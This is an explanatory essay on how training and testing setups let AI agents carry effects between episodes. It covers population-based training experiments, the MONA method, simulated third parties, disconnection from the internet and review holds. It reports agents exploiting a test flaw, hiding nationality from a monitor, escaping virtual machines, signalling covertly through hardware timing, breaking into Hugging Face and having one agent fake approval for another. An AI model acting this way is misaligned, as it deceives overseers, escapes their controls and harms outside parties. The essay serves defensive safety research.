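In the main game, an agent chooses in every round to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its choice in the previous round.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |

In every round, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating is worthwhile for an agent that weights the next round more than half as much as the current one, by the earlier condition w × g > c with g = 1 and c = 1/2.

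The developer in this game wants a myopic agent, so defecting is the right answer and cooperating is a failure. Cooperating here means making any sacrifice that helps a later run, which could include leaving it a stolen password.

If a reset changes the remembered move to "defected" before every round, cooperating always gives a reward of −1 and defecting gives −1/2. Cooperating doesn't improve any later round, so even an agent that valued every future round as much as the current one would defect.

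If a supplier, rather than the sandbox, has the record of the agent's previous move, wiping the sandbox doesn't stop that move from affecting the next episode's reward. The agent doesn't need to remember the move. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the agent never sees its previous move, which affects only its reward.

### What the learners did

The plain learners used policy gradients and counted only the current round's reward. They almost always defected, which means they passed.

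The researchers then added population-based training, a method that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still fully myopic, but many populations ended up cooperating.

This happened even when the method selected after every round, based only on that round's reward. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five learners, each in its own environment, have all been cooperating when learner 1 switches to defecting. What happens next depends on the payoffs.

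| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | What selection does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies learner 1 over learner 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies learner 2 over learner 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
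| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Has nothing to choose between |

A defector gains once in a good environment and is then stuck in the bad one it has created. Selection removes it, even though rewards are never summed over more than one round. The environment links the rounds by storing the last move in state that selection has no access to.

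Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. The learners also cooperated when an outer program replaced population-based training and adjusted them to maximize their total reward over several rounds, but not when the total covered only one round.

Q-learning failed without any selection. A Q-learning agent keeps a running average of the reward from each move and usually picks the move with the higher average. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its last move, so its defections tend to follow defections, with a reward of −1/2, and its cooperative moves tend to follow cooperation, with a reward of 0. An occasional defection after cooperation gets 1/2 and makes defecting look better. The agent then switches to defecting,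 gets −1/2 for its next defections, and switches back to cooperating.

In ten of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent failed by continuing to cooperate. Five of those runs make the problem look more common than it was, because in three of them the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The failures also required a contrived start, with one invented memory of a bad defection and the previous move set to "cooperated". Without this, the agent always learned to defect. Once it had started cooperating, though, it could continue for 50,000 rounds.

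The result also holds for plain prediction. In another test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that were both 0 on average, so its best guess was 0 for each. If it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly 0 in the next round, which made it easier to predict. Plain learners guessed 0, while population-based training often produced learners that guessed badly in one round to make the next easier.

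Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten kinds of reader. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and the more they liked what they saw, the more often they came back. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also changed the readers' interests more and drove some kinds of reader away faster. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, it caused extra change only among those that were right more than 60% of the time. The simulation was crude and had these effects built in, but the pattern suggests that more capable learners are more likely to find such incentives.

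### How this could happen to language models

The learners in these experiments were tiny, some with a single parameter, but selection and correlation could also operate when a company trains a language model.

A company's choices among settings, training methods and saved versions could select for behavior that raises reward in other episodes. Suppose two training runs are identical except that agents in one leave each other notes. Each of these agents gives up 1 unit of reward to write a note and gains 3 from the notes it finds, so the average reward in that run is 2 units higher. A company that keeps the higher-scoring model has selected for writing notes, even though each agent's reward covered only its own episode.

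Within one run, training could reinforce writing to outside state if writing is correlated with reading. Suppose 100 copies of a model share a folder, and half of them open it, gain 3 units of reward from what they read, and lose 1 by adding a note. They finish 2 units ahead of the copies that never opened the folder, so training reinforces everything they did, including the writing. If some copies read without writing, they finish 3 units ahead, and training should gradually favor them. Writing would then die out, unless the model rarely reads without writing.

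In one of the training runs behind OpenAI's research model, serious unauthorized communication between agents increased as training went on. Either mechanism would fit, but so would OpenAI's own explanation, that the habit spread from tasks in which the agents were supposed to work together. A simpler possibility is that agents learned to search shared systems because this can pay off within a single episode, and came across other agents' notes as they searched. OpenAI found that agents in the same run increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training reinforced this. One agent, told to recreate a software package, found a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original program into its answer and got a high reward.

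A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one language model on the same tasks, each with a shared folder where writing a note hurts the current run and helps only later ones. The developer would empty one folder after every episode and never empty the other. After training, the developer would test both models, starting each with an empty folder. If the model trained with the never-emptied folder wrote more notes, training would have favored note-writing for its effect on later episodes.

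A model can also keep a habit after the incentive that produced it is gone. OpenAI reports that most of the agents that kept trying to break into Hugging Face had already found the correct answer to their task. The grader didn't check how they had found it, so the attack didn't raise their scores. The agents were pursuing an incentive that wasn't there, so removing a real one may do little to change the behavior of a model that has already learned to look for it.

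### Moving learners between copies of an environment

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. A developer trains N learners in N copies of an environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next, which then outscores it, so selection works against cooperation. Context swapping therefore keeps training from favoring effects that carry over, without having to erase those effects.

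In the simple games, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating.

Swapping learners between copies of the simulated news site made no clear difference to how much the readers changed, and it slowed down the plain learners. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this case because the copies drift apart, so the right article for one copy's readers is wrong for another's.

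The method's bigger problem is that it assumes the copies of the environment don't affect one another, which is false when agents have outside access. A developer can make 20 copies of a sandbox, but all 20 reach the same supplier. If an agent changes the supplier's opinion of the operator while in sandbox 3, that change is still there when the agent moves to sandbox 4. The developer could assign each agent its own suppliers, but would soon run out of them, and suppliers talk to each other and use the same booking systems.

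With language models, moving agents between environments would leave much of the correlation in place. The agents in a training run are usually copies of one model, so an environment's previous agent probably made the same choice as the next one. Because the copies share weights, helping the next agent would not put the helper's own weights at a disadvantage.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A developer can also shorten the agent's horizon from an episode to a single step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that does this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

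Ordinary reinforcement learning counts all the rewards from the current step to the end of the episode, though later ones may count for somewhat less. At step i, MONA counts only

r(i) + a(i),

where r(i) is the reward at that step and a(i) is an overseer's judgment, made at the same step, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

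The paper proves that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An agent trained in the ordinary way has a control incentive over everything up to the end of the episode. The result follows from a causal diagram like the one for BoMAI, because no arrow leads from later states to anything in the MONA agent's objective.

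In the example of the false email about 300 guests, ordinary training reinforces the lie because the supplier's lower price raises the agent's reward at noon. With MONA, the overseer scores the email at 9:10, before the supplier can reply, which restores the premise that nothing returns in time to affect the score. MONA also trains the agent to weigh only current reward, more strictly than scoring by episode does, although this doesn't guarantee that the agent will think that way.

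Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where an agent could cheat by combining two or more steps, and compared it with ordinary training on the same rewards:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code scored well on these but badly on a hidden set of better ones. With MONA it got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the hidden tests.
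- **Summarizing, then deciding on a loan.** The model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. Given the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant's favorably and an English applicant's doubtfully. The monitor noticed nothing. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.
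- **Blocking a camera.** In a small simulated grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents trained with a long horizon put one box in front of the camera and collected the reward twice, while MONA agents did the task as intended.

The loan result matters for outside state because the summary there is a message from one step to the next, and an agent could hide a message to a later run in an ordinary email in the same way. But the tasks in all three settings were designed so that cheating took several steps, so the results don't show how often such cheating occurs in real training.

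MONA fails if the approval depends on the outcome. In one version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the result served as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass the nationality to the fixed copy. An operator that waits a month to see whether the food arrived before giving approval would create the same problem.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as sending an email that fools both the overseer and the supplier. Another drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. In 2025, they advised against training current systems with MONA because the risks were still limited, but that was before OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real companies.

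Krueger's experiments suggest another weakness. The plain learners were as short-sighted as MONA agents, but they began to cooperate once an outer process selected among them based on their results. A company that trains several models with MONA and keeps the one whose events turn out best could bring back the incentive that MONA removed.

### Simulated suppliers and hotels

If the supplier, the hotel and the bank are all programs inside the sandbox, a reset restores them along with everything else, so the next episode starts independently of the last. A false order to a simulated caterer also doesn't leave a real business with food it can't use.

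The reset has to include the simulation, though. If a company saves money by running one simulated supplier for all its sandboxes, the supplier can accumulate messages as OpenAI's package service did.

The main drawback of simulating third parties is that the simulation is less realistic. If a simulated supplier accepts every polite request, the agent learns to expect the same from real suppliers. It takes a lot of work to build simulated suppliers that remember bad treatment, share information with each other and sometimes go bankrupt. The agent may also learn that its actions have no real consequences and act on that assumption when it is false, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it mistook the real internet for part of a test.

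A simulation can also reach real systems by accident. According to OpenAI, a fictional target in a security test that the company Irregular ran on its models happened to share its name with a real website. This would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. Developers can avoid such a collision by using names that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. Making sure that every connection is closed is harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents it covers happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, so a single partner's mistakes can affect several models.

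### Training without the live internet

An operator can also let agents read the real web without letting them change it. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now search and browse a stored copy of the web during all training. OpenAI announced the rule on October 23, 2026, and says it will keep it until better safeguards exist. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9.

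OpenAI made the change after a model got online during a training run on September 20 through a misconfigured DNS server, a computer that looks up website addresses. OpenAI then paused its top training work for 11 days.

Without live access, an agent can't email a supplier or post on a wiki, so nothing can come back from them before the episode is scored or during the next one. Disconnection supports the same two premises as simulation, but unlike simulation, it gives the agent nobody to practice on. The stored pages the agent uses instead also go out of date, and it can't learn to make a booking from them because that requires a website that responds.

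The new setup keeps some outside links because they are needed to run and monitor the tests. To find the remaining gaps, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the setup, using hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that models read and write). Some agents combined several software bugs to escape from their virtual machines. Others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of hardware the machines shared.

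Such a signal leaves no file for a reset to delete. It is also lost if no agent is receiving it, so unlike a note, it can't last until the next run. But training systems run many agents at once, and if their runs overlap, one agent could pass a message to another before the sender's sandbox disappears.

OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for hidden signals. According to Constantin, its agents found no easy way out that the monitors would miss. OpenAI still expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. That seems right, since the exercise could reveal only what current models can find.

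### Holding actions for review

If the agent has to act on real people, the operator can still delay the action. For example, the agent can write an email to an outbox that the operator controls, which sends the email only after a person or another program approves it. Until then, the operator can delete it completely.

Holding an action for review does not fix any of the four premises, because the supplier can still answer an approved email before noon and remember it next week. Review does help with harm that the premises do not cover. For example, a reviewer could notice that the guest list was about to go to a stranger, even though the mistake would never have affected the agent's reward.

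Review takes time and money, so an operator will want to hold only some actions. Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, h the harm it would do and r the cost of the review. Holding it pays if

p × q × h > r.

Suppose 2% of the agent's actions are mistakes, a reviewer catches 80% of them, and a two-minute check costs 1 euro. For a payment that could lose 1,000 euros, the check prevents an average loss of 16 euros. For a hotel inquiry that could cause 10 euros of harm, it prevents only 0.16 euros, which is less than the check costs. The formula works only if h includes harm to other people, which an operator might be tempted to leave out.

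After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested how well automated review would have worked. Its review system for released products, which it had not used in the evaluation, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved some of its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the monitoring may work less well on the next one.

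An alert also differs from a hold because the agent keeps working while someone reads it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of one of the most serious alerts. A payment on an instant network would be final long before then. Anthropic's newer monitor immediately blocks attempts to leave a test environment. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company lifted its pause on outside cybersecurity tests along with this and other changes.

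The approval has to come from someone the agents can't imitate. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent held its action for review because it doubted that it had permission to run code on another company's servers. A second agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and went ahead.

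Review can also go wrong if it feeds back into training. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending harmful software while a scanner checks everything it sends. If the developer uses the scanner's results as a training signal, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Similarly, if an operator lowers an agent's reward for every rejected email, the agent could learn to write emails that are better at getting past the reviewer. Using rejections only to block emails is safer than also training on them, but the training then omits useful information about what the agent does wrong.

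### Agents whose job is to act outside

Simulation and disconnection work in training and testing because the agent doesn't have to accomplish anything real there. In deployment it does, since an event planner's customers, for example, want a real hotel. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes the company's research settings from those in which customers use its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents sandbox containment as a measure for research, and close monitoring and protection against misuse as measures for models in use.

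Those protections can make a large difference. In a test OpenAI built after the July incident, giving its models the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But a company's products run far more often than its tests. If the rate fell from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 100,000, ten million runs would still produce about 100 cases. The test also used the same kind of break-in exercise as the incident, so the reduction might differ for an agent that books hotels.

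Permission to use the internet doesn't determine which actions an agent may take there. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so faulty isolation wasn't the cause. Anthropic adds that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

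Of the other remedies, context swapping can't help after training, and MONA helps only through what the model has already learned. Holding actions for review still works after training, and is most useful where mistakes would be serious and the actions are rare enough for a person to check. An agent that sends thousands of messages a day needs an automated reviewer for most of them, so the operator has to rely on a second model to detect the first one's mistakes.

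Many developers also train their models on data from how people use their products. Suppose a company trains its next event-planning model on records of successful bookings. Some of the low prices in those records came from suppliers who remembered an earlier run, in which the agent had been considerate or had promised them business that never came. Training on these records could favor behavior whose effects carry over between runs, even if the original model was trained in a perfectly sealed sandbox. The company could leave such bookings out of the training data, but it would first have to find out why each supplier offered a low price.
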